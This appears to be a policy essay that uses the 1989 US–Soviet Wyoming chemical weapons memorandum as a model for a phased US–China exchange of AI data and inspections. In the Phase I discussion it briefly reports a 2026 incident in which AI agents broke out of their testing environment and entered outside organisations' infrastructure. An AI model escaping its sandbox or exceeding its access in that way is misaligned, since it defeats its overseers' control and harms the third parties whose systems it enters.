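# The 1989 Wyoming Memorandum on Chemical Weapons as a Model for US–China AI Transparency

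## What did the Wyoming Memorandum require, and why was it signed?

In the Wyoming Memorandum of September 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other what chemical weapons they held and to let each other's experts inspect them, before any treaty required either country to give up any weapons. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold government talks on artificial intelligence, called the Super Intelligence Dialogue. They face a similar opening problem of how rivals can start exchanging facts about a dangerous technology that they have not agreed to limit.

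### The Geneva talks and the Jackson Hole meeting

In 1989 about forty states were negotiating a global ban on chemical weapons at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. Governments had submitted draft conventions in the 1970s, and the United States and the Soviet Union had held their own negotiations between 1976 and 1980, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The later draft convention grew out of a 1984 US proposal, according to *Arms Control* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In July 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on some key issues, but the head of the US delegation, Max Friedersdorf, saw no "reason to be euphoric", the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1989). As the multilateral work slowed, the direct US–Soviet talks became more important,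 according to Bowman's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), a briefing for Congress.

A chemical weapons ban requires an inventory, because inspectors cannot confirm that a state has destroyed its weapons unless they know what it had. Both governments kept the details of their stockpiles secret. The Soviet Union said it had stopped making chemical weapons, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US, USSR Maneuver in Chemical Arms Debate* noted in October 1989, but the two sides had no agreed procedure for verification, or checking whether a declaration is true or a commitment is kept. A US fact sheet, *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), describes the memorandum, which provided for a bilateral exchange of information, as an American proposal and a goal of US policy since 1984.

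James Baker, the US secretary of state, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 22 and 23 September 1989. They spent much of the meeting on nuclear arms, and signed the chemical weapons memorandum on the 23rd. On the eve of signature, some officials had warned that last-minute snags could delay it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*. In the joint statement they sent to the United Nations, Baker and Shevardnadze (1989; French edition, *Lettre datée du 25 septembre 1989*) said the memorandum was meant to speed up work on a global ban and to create more openness and confidence between their countries.

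Arms controllers call such an agreement a confidence-building measure, a step that helps rivals know more about each other without limiting what they may own or build. At the same meeting, the two governments were preparing a parallel agreement on nuclear weapons, based on the premise that they could try out verification methods before finishing the treaty that would need them. The Los Angeles Times called this a new principle in arms control talks. The chemical memorandum applied the same idea to a treaty that about forty states still had to agree on.

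### Phase I: totals, locations and visits to sites the host chose

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1990) reproduces the memorandum as an annex. Its core is a data exchange in which each side formally declared to the other what it held and where. The exchange had two phases, the first with visits and the second with inspections. Each declaration had to be current on the day of the exchange and cover every relevant site, including sites abroad where weapons were stored.

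The two governments took their definitions from the draft convention then under negotiation in Geneva, which spared them a separate argument over terms. But a version of the draft from early 1990, which the Conference on Disarmament (1990) printed with its annual report, still carried a note that negotiators had not yet agreed on what a "chemical weapons production facility" was.

| Subject | Phase I data | Phase II data |
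|---|---|---|
| Stockpile as a whole | Total in agent tons (the weight of the chemical itself); common name of each chemical; share of each in munitions and in storage containers | Chemical name of each |
| Storage sites | Exact location; chemicals held there; share of the national total; types of munition | Detailed inventory, with quantities |
| Production plants | Exact location; chemicals made there, past or present | Capacity; preliminary plans for closing and destroying each plant |
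| Destruction plants | Exact location, including plants only planned | Preliminary plans for destroying the stockpile, with the features of the plants and a timetable |
| Small plant for permitted production of high-risk chemicals | None | Exact location and capacity |
| Laboratories, test sites and other development facilities used since 1 January 1946 | None | Exact location, nature and general scope of work |

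The Phase I items were more specific than the memorandum's term for them, "general data", suggests. They included the exact location of nearly every depot, and a reader could estimate roughly how much each one held by multiplying the national total by the site's share. Phase II would break each depot's holdings down into an inventory. It would also cover how much each side could produce and where it had developed its weapons, which Phase I barely addressed.

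For security reasons, each government could temporarily withhold the locations of storage sites holding up to two percent of its stockpile. It would group their contents under the heading "other storage locations" and supply the precise data later in Phase I. (The agency's text reads "more than two percent", but a "not" has probably dropped out, since that wording would have let a government hide almost everything.)

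The Phase I data were due by 31 December 1989. Visits were to begin by 30 June 1990, provided that the two sides had agreed on how many there would be and on the practical arrangements. Each side had to admit the other to some of its chemical weapons storage and production facilities and to two industrial chemical plants, and the host chose every site. The industrial plants mattered because a global ban would also have to cover the civilian chemical industry, which uses the same equipment and some of the same chemicals for peaceful purposes.

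### Phase II: inventories and inspections

In Phase II, the visits became inspections to verify the detailed data. The fact sheet *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* gives five inspections for each side: two routine, one trial challenge and two challenge. It lists them together with updated implementing documents that the two governments signed in January 1994, so this split may date from then rather than from Jackson Hole.

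Routine inspections are planned and check the data given about a declared site, while challenge inspections come at short notice, at a site the inspecting side picks. Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, recalls in *Inspections on Request* that negotiators first thought of challenge inspections as dramatic measures of last resort with a high political profile. A trial version let both governments rehearse the procedure when no accusation depended on the result.

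The Geneva draft of early 1990 is the best guide to what the negotiators then expected inspectors to do, although it was written for an international inspectorate that did not yet exist. The Conference on Disarmament was still choosing between 12, 24, 36 and 48 hours' notice for routine inspections. Inspectors would give at least 72 hours' notice before the first inspection of a declared site, when they would check the declaration and prepare the rules for later visits.

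The draft rules for challenge inspections were much tougher. The state requesting the inspection would specify the site by map coordinates, to the nearest second of arc. The inspected state would get perhaps 12 hours' warning before the team landed. On arrival, the inspectors could patrol the perimeter, post people at the exits and search vehicles, so that nobody could drive evidence away. Under what the draft calls "managed access", the inspected state could lock papers in safes, cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. But it would then have to satisfy the inspectors that whatever it had covered was unrelated to the suspected violation.

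Much of this was still in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording not yet agreed, so there was good reason to experiment. The memorandum's stated aims included giving each side confidence in the inspection procedures that the convention would use and helping the negotiators write the convention.

The best evidence suggests that inspectors could not visit a site the other side had left off its list. The *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* describes all five inspections as taking place at facilities chosen from the other side's declared sites. In the 1990 destruction agreement, the two governments also promised to arrange trial challenge inspections "at facilities not declared under the Memorandum", which would have made little sense if the memorandum already gave them that right. The Phase II challenge inspections could therefore catch a false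 inventory at a declared depot but could not find a secret depot.

Phase I had calendar deadlines, but the timing of Phase II depended on the Geneva treaty. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Phase II's more detailed data exchange and short-notice inspections would take place only just before countries signed the treaty. Each government could therefore check the other's figures shortly before committing itself, and neither had to open its depots for a treaty that might never be signed. But any delay in Geneva, including one caused by a third country, would also delay the inspections.

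### Who could see the data, and what happened to doubts

Each side agreed to protect the data it received and not to disclose them without the explicit consent of the side that had provided them. This confidentiality covered the data but not the memorandum itself, and in February 1990 both governments sent their documents from the Wyoming meeting to the Conference on Disarmament.

A declassified draft of the US government's *Phase I Data Pertaining to the Memorandum of Understanding* shows how this worked. Its cover is marked secret and, as far as the damaged stamp can be read, releasable to the USSR. The draft lists the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard agent, lewisite and the components of binary weapons (munitions that keep two less toxic chemicals apart and combine them to make the nerve agent). It also names nine storage sites, from Anniston in Alabama to Johnston Atoll in the Pacific,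 most with coordinates to the second. The quantities and percentages meant for Soviet officials are blacked out in the version that the US government later released to the public.

The draft also shows how much clerical work a declaration involves. The drafters had to decide how to treat spray tanks and mobile filling equipment that contained no agent, production plants that had long since been dismantled, and old recovered shells whose contents nobody had identified. The shells got a separate section, with columns for the number of items and the estimated weight of agent. Some coordinates in the draft had not yet been filled in and were marked with rows of Xs.

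Confidentiality made the exchange possible, because neither military would have published such lists. It also meant that fewer people could find mistakes. Other delegations in Geneva, independent scientists and the press could not check the declarations against what they knew, so each government relied on its own intelligence and on what its visitors saw.

The *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* mentions periodic meetings at which the two sides could ask questions about the data and resolve ambiguities and concerns, but it mentions no arbitrator or penalty. The 1990 destruction agreement similarly left each government to judge whether the other was complying and to report its conclusion. This arrangement is natural with only two parties, but it allowed a side to answer questions badly or slowly and lose nothing except the other's trust.

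### Why the steps came in this order

The two sides exchanged general data first because it was less sensitive and gave visitors something to compare with what they saw. A visit to a site the host chose proves very little about the host's other sites, but it helps both sides prepare for visits at short notice. The visitors learn what a depot looks like and how its staff keep records, and the hosts learn how to receive foreign officers without exposing unrelated secrets.

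Letting the inspectors choose the sites made a false inventory harder to hide. Suppose that one of the nine depots in the American draft had a false inventory, and that the Soviet side used all five of its inspections on different depots picked at random from the nine. The inspectors would have had a five in nine chance of visiting the depot with the false inventory. If the Americans had picked the sites, they could have steered every visit away from it. Under either rule, the inspectors would have had no chance of visiting a depot that was missing from the list.

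None of these steps required either side to destroy a weapon or stop making one. The Phase II data were to include plans for destruction, but only preliminary ones, for a convention that did not yet exist. The two sides still disagreed about actual cuts. Two days after the signing, President George H. W. Bush offered at the United Nations to eliminate 80 percent of the US stockpile if the Soviet Union did the same, and Shevardnadze answered with an offer to scrap both arsenals entirely if the United States stopped producing binary weapons. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Washington had quietly decided it should keep the right to build those weapons even after a global ban was signed. Elisa Harris of the Brookings Institution called that position "a treaty stopper".

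Leaving all this aside let the two governments start exchanging facts while they went on arguing about reductions. Any reductions would also depend on those facts, since a promise to destroy half of a stockpile means little until both sides know how large it is. When Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1990 to destroy weapons, they set the first target at 50 percent of the quantity each had declared under the memorandum.

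## What happened when the two sides carried it out?

The two governments carried out Phase I almost exactly on schedule. Phase II came two years late and was much reduced. By then, diplomats in Geneva had already finished the treaty it was meant to help them write.

### The first declarations and visits

The two sides exchanged their Phase I data on 29 December 1989, two days before the deadline. The United States declared 29,000 metric tons of chemical agent and the Soviet Union 40,000, according to GAO's 1991 report. In a March 1994 follow-up report, GAO said the Soviet stocks were in seven places and put the American total at about 31,000 tons. The two American figures may differ mostly because of units, since 29,000 metric tons is about 32,000 short tons.

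In March 1990, officials agreed on guidelines for the visits, and each country then sent experts on three visits to the other. The Americans saw storage depots in June 1990 and January 1991. In August 1990 they toured a prototype destruction plant, a store for bulk agent, former weapons plants and industrial chemical plants. Soviet experts went to a storage depot in June 1990. In July and August they saw a private chemical plant, an arsenal that had made chemical weapons and an Army storage area, and in February 1991 they saw chemical manufacturing plants and a destruction plant.

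Phase I ended in February 1991, when the last Soviet visit took place. The US government's 1996 fact sheet gives that date, but the Federation of American Scientists' summary page, *Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding (Wyoming MOU)*, gives 1990.

The published accounts describe the types of sites visited, including a prototype destruction plant, but do not name the sites. The plant was probably the one at Chapayevsk, which the Soviet Union built in 1986 and never opened because of local safety concerns. After seeing the sites there, the American experts concluded that the Soviet Union could not destroy its weapons without far more money and technology. It had no working destruction plant, and its plans and budgets were unfinished.

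The visits could not test the figure of 40,000 tons because the hosts had chosen the sites. By August 1990, the Soviet Union had already signed a promise to destroy its weapons quickly, and the visits showed that it would struggle to keep that promise.

### The destruction agreement that never took effect

The 1990 destruction agreement took about eight months to negotiate. The State Department's *Press Fact Sheets for the Summit* (1990), a confidential set of drafts for the White House, traces it to President Bush's offer of September 1989. In February 1990 the two governments agreed in principle to cut their chemical weapons to equal, low levels and to have a text ready for the summit. They settled the main provisions in May and signed on 1 June.

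Each side would stop production when the agreement took effect, begin destroying weapons by the end of 1992 and hold no more than 5,000 tons by the end of 2002. To meet that limit, the Soviet Union would have to destroy seven-eighths of the stockpile it had declared. Inspectors would stay permanently at the destruction plants and could visit each storage depot once a year. The White House (1990) said it would submit the agreement to Congress for approval.

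The destruction agreement never entered into force. The memorandum had taken effect when it was signed, but the agreement required a formal exchange of acceptances, and the two sides first had to write the inspection procedures. They missed their own deadline of 31 December 1990.

The hardest question was what to do with Russia's former weapons plants. Russia had typically made weapons and ordinary chemicals in the same plants, so demolishing them would have destroyed useful industry, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). Russia wanted to convert the plants to civilian use instead. Negotiators reached an accord on conversion in March 1993, but the Russian government rejected it and asked for more latitude, GAO reported.

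Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, writes in *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program* (2019) that the United States kept trying to bring the agreement into effect until 1997, and that Russia destroyed no chemical weapons until about 2003. In September 2017, Russia announced that it had finished destroying its declared stockpile under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The work cost roughly $10 billion, of which other countries paid about a fifth. The United States had begun destroying its own weapons at Johnston Atoll in July 1990, but GAO attributes that to a directive from Congress, not to the agreement.

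### Why Phase II missed the treaty

The memorandum required the two sides to exchange detailed data at least four months before negotiators initialed the global convention. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence puts the due date in the spring of 1992. The Soviet Union had dissolved a few months earlier, and Russia had accepted Soviet arms control obligations.

On 17 June 1992, Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, renewed their support for the memorandum. In the *Joint Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1992), they promised to carry out the detailed exchange and inspections as soon as they could complete the arrangements, and to bring an updated destruction agreement into force promptly. They also said the Geneva talks could finish by the end of August. That was less than four months away, so they had in effect given up the original order of events.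 The negotiators finished the convention on 3 September 1992, and governments began signing it on 13 January 1993, still without any Phase II data.

The Senate committee blamed Russian foot-dragging and gave several reasons for it. Russia worried about the cost of the inspections, disliked the rules on destroying and converting plants, and had nobody coordinating the agencies involved. The committee also suspected that Russia feared embarrassment if inspectors checked its figures, but US executive branch officials doubted that this mattered much.

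But the United States also cut back the Phase II inspections. In March 1993 it decided to reduce their number to ten and drop visits to undeclared sites, and in November it reduced the number to five. Officials said they wanted to get the process moving. The Senate committee understood that the March decision also reflected American unease about how far the original inspections would reach. Government lawyers had pointed out that, without new legislation, the United States could not guarantee Russian inspectors access to private property.

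The text of the memorandum, which the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reprinted, shows how much the two sides gave up:

| Inspections allowed to each side | Memorandum of 1989 | Documents of January 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| At declared sites | Up to 5 | 5 (2 routine, 1 trial challenge, 2 challenge) |
| Challenge inspections before the convention was initialed | Up to 5 | None |
| Challenge inspections while legislatures considered the convention | Up to 5 | None |

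The 1989 text allowed challenge inspections at "any location or facility of the other side", with some limits on sites in third countries, so inspectors could have asked to see a suspected secret depot. In the 1994 documents, the two governments restricted inspections to declared sites, removing that right before anyone had used it.

Money probably helped end the delay. The United States had set aside $55 million to help Russia destroy its weapons, but it refused to commit most of this until there was a specific plan for exchanging detailed data, according to GAO. By the end of 1993 it had committed or spent only $2.7 million. In January 1994 the two countries agreed on a work plan for the aid, and on the 14th they signed the Phase II documents in Moscow. No source shows that the aid was decisive, but the condition attached to it gave Russia a reason to sign that it had lacked in 1992.

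Under the new timetable, the data exchange was to begin in mid-April 1994 and end by late May, but the two sides completed it in June. They then argued about the equipment that the American inspectors wanted to bring. Russia at first rejected both the technical instruments and the safety gear, but later accepted the most essential safety gear. The Americans carried out their trial challenge inspection at a declared storage depot in Russia in late August, just as the period allowed for it was ending.

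When the Senate committee reported on 30 September 1994, that was still the only inspection either side had made. The other nine had to take place by 10 November. FAS says each country completed five inspections in 1994, but the government's 1996 fact sheet says only that the documents "allowed" five. None of these accounts gives the results. The Senate committee had already concluded that so few inspections would add little to verification, though they could build confidence and prepare both sides for later inspections.

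### What the Russian declarations left out

American officials mainly doubted the Russian data on the size of the stockpile and the existence of a new family of nerve agents. The evidence for the second doubt is much stronger.

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, American estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about 400,000 tons and British estimates put it at about 300,000, according to Leitenberg. The Soviet Union said in 1987 that it had "no more than" 50,000 tons, and in 1989 it declared 40,000, about a tenth of the American estimate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that three Russian scientists also publicly disputed the declaration. Moscow kept to that figure, repeating it in October 1993 and later declaring 39,967 tons under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

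The Soviet figure may have been wrong even though it was repeated, and the Western estimates may have been wrong too. A third possibility is that the declaration was roughly accurate when it was made but still misleading. Leitenberg says that in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, reportedly ordered officials to gather the stocks at seven sites, bury some weapons and dump others in the Black Sea, so that the total would look comparable to the American one. Since the memorandum asked only for current data, the declaration would not have included weapons destroyed before December 1989. A visit to all seven depots could not have established which explanation was correct, and nothing published since has done so.

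The second dispute began when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet weapons programme, disclosed in Moscow newspapers in 1991 and 1992 that the programme had developed a new class of nerve agents, now known as Novichok. Leitenberg traces the work to a decision by the Soviet leadership in May 1971. A secret decree in 1983 ordered binary versions, partly so that their components would resemble ordinary industrial chemicals and escape detection by inspectors under a future treaty. The Soviet Union built a pilot plant at Nukus in Uzbekistan in 1986, the year before it announced that it was ending production. The chemists made hundreds of variants, and the armed forces accepted one for use.

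Phase II should have revealed much of this, because each side had to declare its development laboratories and test sites. But in June 1994 a State Department spokesman said that Russia had yet to admit to a binary weapons programme, according to press reports cited by the Senate committee. Leitenberg says that Russia did acknowledge Novichok development to American officials that year, but defended it as legitimate. The admission may have come after June, or it may not have covered binary weapons. Russia made it privately, and Leitenberg says that it has never admitted the programme to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention.

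The Senate committee considered innocent explanations for the gaps in the data, including confusion, rivalry between agencies and the lack of an institution that could compel full answers. These could explain errors in an inventory, but they explain the Novichok omission less well, because senior people knew about the programme. According to Leitenberg, Gorbachev secretly awarded the Lenin Prize for the work to three men in April 1991, including General Anatoly Kuntsevich. Yeltsin later put Kuntsevich in charge of the Russian commission that dealt with the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

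Developing the agents did not in itself break the memorandum, which did not limit weapons. Russia could break it only by making a false or incomplete declaration. GAO likewise said in March 1994 that Russia was not violating its existing obligations, even if it was still developing binary weapons, because neither the convention nor the destruction agreement was in force.

The doubts lasted for decades. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the US government told Congress in 2002 that it could not certify Russia's commitment to arms control, partly because it wanted more information about the earlier work on new agents. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. He survived, but a person who later found the discarded device died. According to The Washington Times (2020),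 an American compliance report concluded that the attack "indicates Russia retains an undeclared chemical weapons program". Russia has denied having one. The attack confirms Mirzayanov's central claim that the agents existed, but it is not evidence about the missing hundreds of thousands of tons.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention owed to the memorandum

Negotiators finished the text of the convention almost two years before the first Phase II inspection, so Phase II cannot have shaped it. GAO concluded that the convention "did not receive the full benefits" that the two governments had expected from their bilateral agreements. Phase II was also not necessary for the treaty, since about 130 countries signed in January 1993, before the inspections began.

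Phase I took place early enough that Soviet and American diplomats in Geneva could draw on what their experts had seen, but none of the accounts links a particular clause of the convention to a particular visit. The order of events is not enough to show influence. In August 1990, while Soviet experts were touring American sites, a US policy review concluded that challenge inspections should be limited near certain sensitive installations. Timing alone could also suggest that the visits made Washington less willing to accept inspections.

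The documented influence was on practice, and it came after the convention opened for signature, when a Preparatory Commission in The Hague began working out inspection procedures and setting up the OPCW. The *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* says that experience from the bilateral inspections contributed to this work, but gives no example. FAS says, more cautiously, that the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Pentagon office that took part in the Phase I visits and led the Phase II inspections, gained experience that was useful for the convention "to some extent".

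That agency's inspectors worked for the United States, but the convention needed international inspectors. By 1994 the United States had offered the Preparatory Commission course materials, instructors, a basic training course and sites for mock inspections, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Some of that help may well have drawn on the memorandum, but the committee does not say so.

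When planners drew up the budget for the new OPCW, they assumed that the United States and Russia would do most of the monitoring at each other's sites under the 1990 destruction agreement. The Senate committee warned that if the agreement failed, the OPCW would not have enough inspectors for the two largest stockpiles in the world.

Other causes explain the treaty better than the memorandum does. Gorbachev announced the end of Soviet production in April 1987, and Shevardnadze accepted mandatory short-notice inspections that August. In October 1987 the Soviet Union showed Western observers around part of its main test site at Shikhany. These steps came about two years before the memorandum. Leitenberg thinks the memorandum would never have existed without Gorbachev. In a 1993 paper for industry, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credited the shock of chemical warfare between Iran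 and Iraq with reviving the talks.

The United States removed another obstacle to the convention by abandoning part of the bilateral deal. It had wanted to keep a small stockpile, set at 500 tons in the 1990 destruction agreement, until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the ban. Other Western and developing countries objected. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Bush dropped the demand in May 1991, partly because he concluded that it made a treaty impossible and partly because the Gulf War suggested that conventional forces could deter chemical attack.

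The Soviet collapse may have added to the urgency felt by the Geneva negotiators, who by early 1992 believed they had only a short time to finish before political interest faded. Its effect on the memorandum is clearer. Leitenberg writes that the generals regained control of chemical weapons policy after Gorbachev and argued that the global convention would be enough. The political conditions that had made the memorandum possible ended before its more demanding half began.

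## What would a two-phase exchange on AI look like?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. The text they published in September does not require either country to declare the AI systems it has built or to let in the other's experts, both of which the Wyoming Memorandum required for chemical weapons.

### Where the talks stand

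The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel ended when the administration changed in Washington. The two governments then went more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called this remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

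Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said afterwards that they had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each side could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency".

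Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published readouts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American readout announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese readout calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". Both add a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, noted that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

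It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention the dialogue or the channel. Five days later, a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

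There seems to be no public account of a separate session that month or of the incident channel opening. According to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), Bessent said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks again in Shenzhen. The two governments may therefore have counted their talks around the summit as the November exchange.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But the claim rests on Bessent's account, since the Chinese readout refers only to human control in general. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

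### What the existing proposals ask for

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. The Wyoming Memorandum did include verification, so a similar exchange on AI would require more than the two governments agreed to in September.

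Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, is more doubtful about an agreement that would govern AI development. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published during Xi's visit, he calls such a deal "exceedingly unlikely" for now. He argues that rivals have limited strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal or when one had concluded that it could not win. SALT II, START and New START set the same caps for both sides on the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. McGuire attributes the Soviet concession to Gorbachev's belief that his country could not afford the arms race.

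McGuire estimates that American AI companies are six months to a year ahead, and he believes China still thinks it can overtake them. He therefore wants Washington to convince Beijing that it cannot catch up before seeking a deal. But his examples are all agreements that restricted weapons or their testing, so they do not rule out an exchange of facts that sets no limits. He also supports dialogue about risks. His argument gives Washington a reason to want accurate figures on computing power if they would show Beijing how far behind it is, though Beijing would then have a reason to withhold them.

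*The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) comes closest to proposing a phased exchange. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants a series of narrow agreements on extreme risks, crisis management and verification tools, each building trust for a more ambitious one. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China takes a similar view, calling a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggesting technical exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises, work on shared terms and a way to communicate about incidents.

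Writers on AI have also drawn on Cold War verification trials. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. The mapping below illustrates how the 1989 sequence for chemical weapons could apply to AI. The US and Chinese governments have not proposed it, and neither have any of these writers.

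### Phase I: general data and visits

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A developer produces one in a training run, the computation that turns data into a model. Compute is the computing power a training run uses, and engineers often count it in operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

A War on the Rocks article on AI verification suggests asking what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what else the inspectors would learn, and whether they would detect a problem soon enough to matter. The table applies the first three questions to each item.

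| Item | What it would reveal | Who holds the information | Closest proposal for the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase I** | | | |
| Developers of frontier models | Which companies and state bodies are in the race | Developers; governments, for any secret programme | Bessent's call for "more transparency" |
| Large data centres | Where each side could train a frontier model | Data centre operators and power companies | The same |
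| Total compute | The size of the gap between the two countries, and how well export controls work | Chip makers, cloud companies and export licensing offices | The same |
| Safety tests used | What developers check before they release a model | Developers and outside evaluators | Bessent's exchange on testing; Singer's technical exchanges |
| Incidents | Failures, and sometimes the weaknesses behind them | Developers and the victims | The incident channel agreed in September |
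| Visits to sites the host picks | How a site works and what records its staff keep | Site operators | Singer's technical exchanges |
| **Phase II** | | | |
| Chips at each site | The largest training run the site could host in a given time | Data centre operators | Singer's investment in verification tools |
| Declared training runs | How much compute went into each model | Developers | The same |
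| A small quota of inspections | Whether the declared figures are right | Site operators | The same |

The existing proposals are most specific about safety tests and incidents, and much vaguer about compute. This is roughly the reverse of 1989, when the United States and the Soviet Union began with the size and location of their stockpiles. An AI exchange could reasonably start with tests and incidents, where the US and Chinese governments already have some agreement, and add the rest of Phase I later.

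Singer suggests that the two sides compare their broad approaches to safety testing but withhold the specific methods they use to make a model behave dangerously. A declaration could then list the dangers each developer tests for, such as help with making pathogens or breaking into computer systems. It could also include who runs the tests, whether they run them before release, and what result would lead the developer to restrict access. Singer thinks American experts could explain how they decided who should have access to Mythos, which he describes as Anthropic's most advanced model. He says Chinese evaluations are improving but less mature than Western ones, so China might learn more from this part of the exchange. The United States would also benefit if Chinese developers got better at catching dangerous models, since the harm from those models could cross borders.

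Each government could declare its data centres once, as of a fixed day, but a warning about an AI system that has escaped control is useful only if it arrives quickly. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, AI agents broke out of their testing environment and got into the internal infrastructure of outside organisations. If something similar reached a Chinese company, a useful first notice would include when the incident began, which systems the agents had entered and whether the developer had stopped them, but it could leave out the software flaw they used. The scholar quoted by AI Safety in China warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and an early notice would make that less likely.

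The governments have not published rules for the channel. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that draws on people close to the negotiations, says they would have to settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens when a side fails to report. It also calls for them to agree first on what counts as a serious risk or a serious loss of control. With no draft treaty to borrow from, the two governments would have to write most of their own definitions, including how many chips make a data centre "large".

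The rules for total compute would have to cover holdings abroad, as the memorandum did, because AI developers can rent computing power overseas. A few days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to AsiaOne. If each government listed only the sites on its own territory, the exchange would miss data centres in third countries. If each listed whatever its companies owned or rented, some sites would appear twice. To avoid both problems, the owner's government could declare the data centre and the tenant's government could declare the training run.

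The total would also have to distinguish between types of chip, because one modern chip may do the work of several older ones. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them, and that China's own chips were probably "many years behind". A Chinese breakdown by type would help American officials test that belief. It would also show them where export controls had failed, which gives China a strong reason to refuse or to understate its numbers.

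Phase I visits could include one large data centre and one laboratory that tests models for safety, both chosen by the host. Visitors to the data centre would see how staff arrange and power the chips and how they record which customer used which machines. Visiting teams would need engineers to understand this, so the two governments would have to avoid repeating the mismatch between their delegations at the 2024 Geneva talks. As in 1989, the visits would prepare both sides for inspections without confirming the national total.

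Other countries may want a role in the exchange. Yuyuan Tantian says that more countries should have a voice in AI discussions, while *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that Washington and Beijing disagree about the role of the United Nations. As a compromise based on the 1989 arrangement, the two governments could publish their definitions and visit procedures for others to use but keep the figures confidential.

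### Phase II: chip counts, training runs and inspections

When asked whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his answer to illustrate the general problem that a country cannot easily tell whether a rival is keeping its promises. Phase II would test whether the two sides could check the facts on which a promise to pause would depend, without committing either side to a pause.

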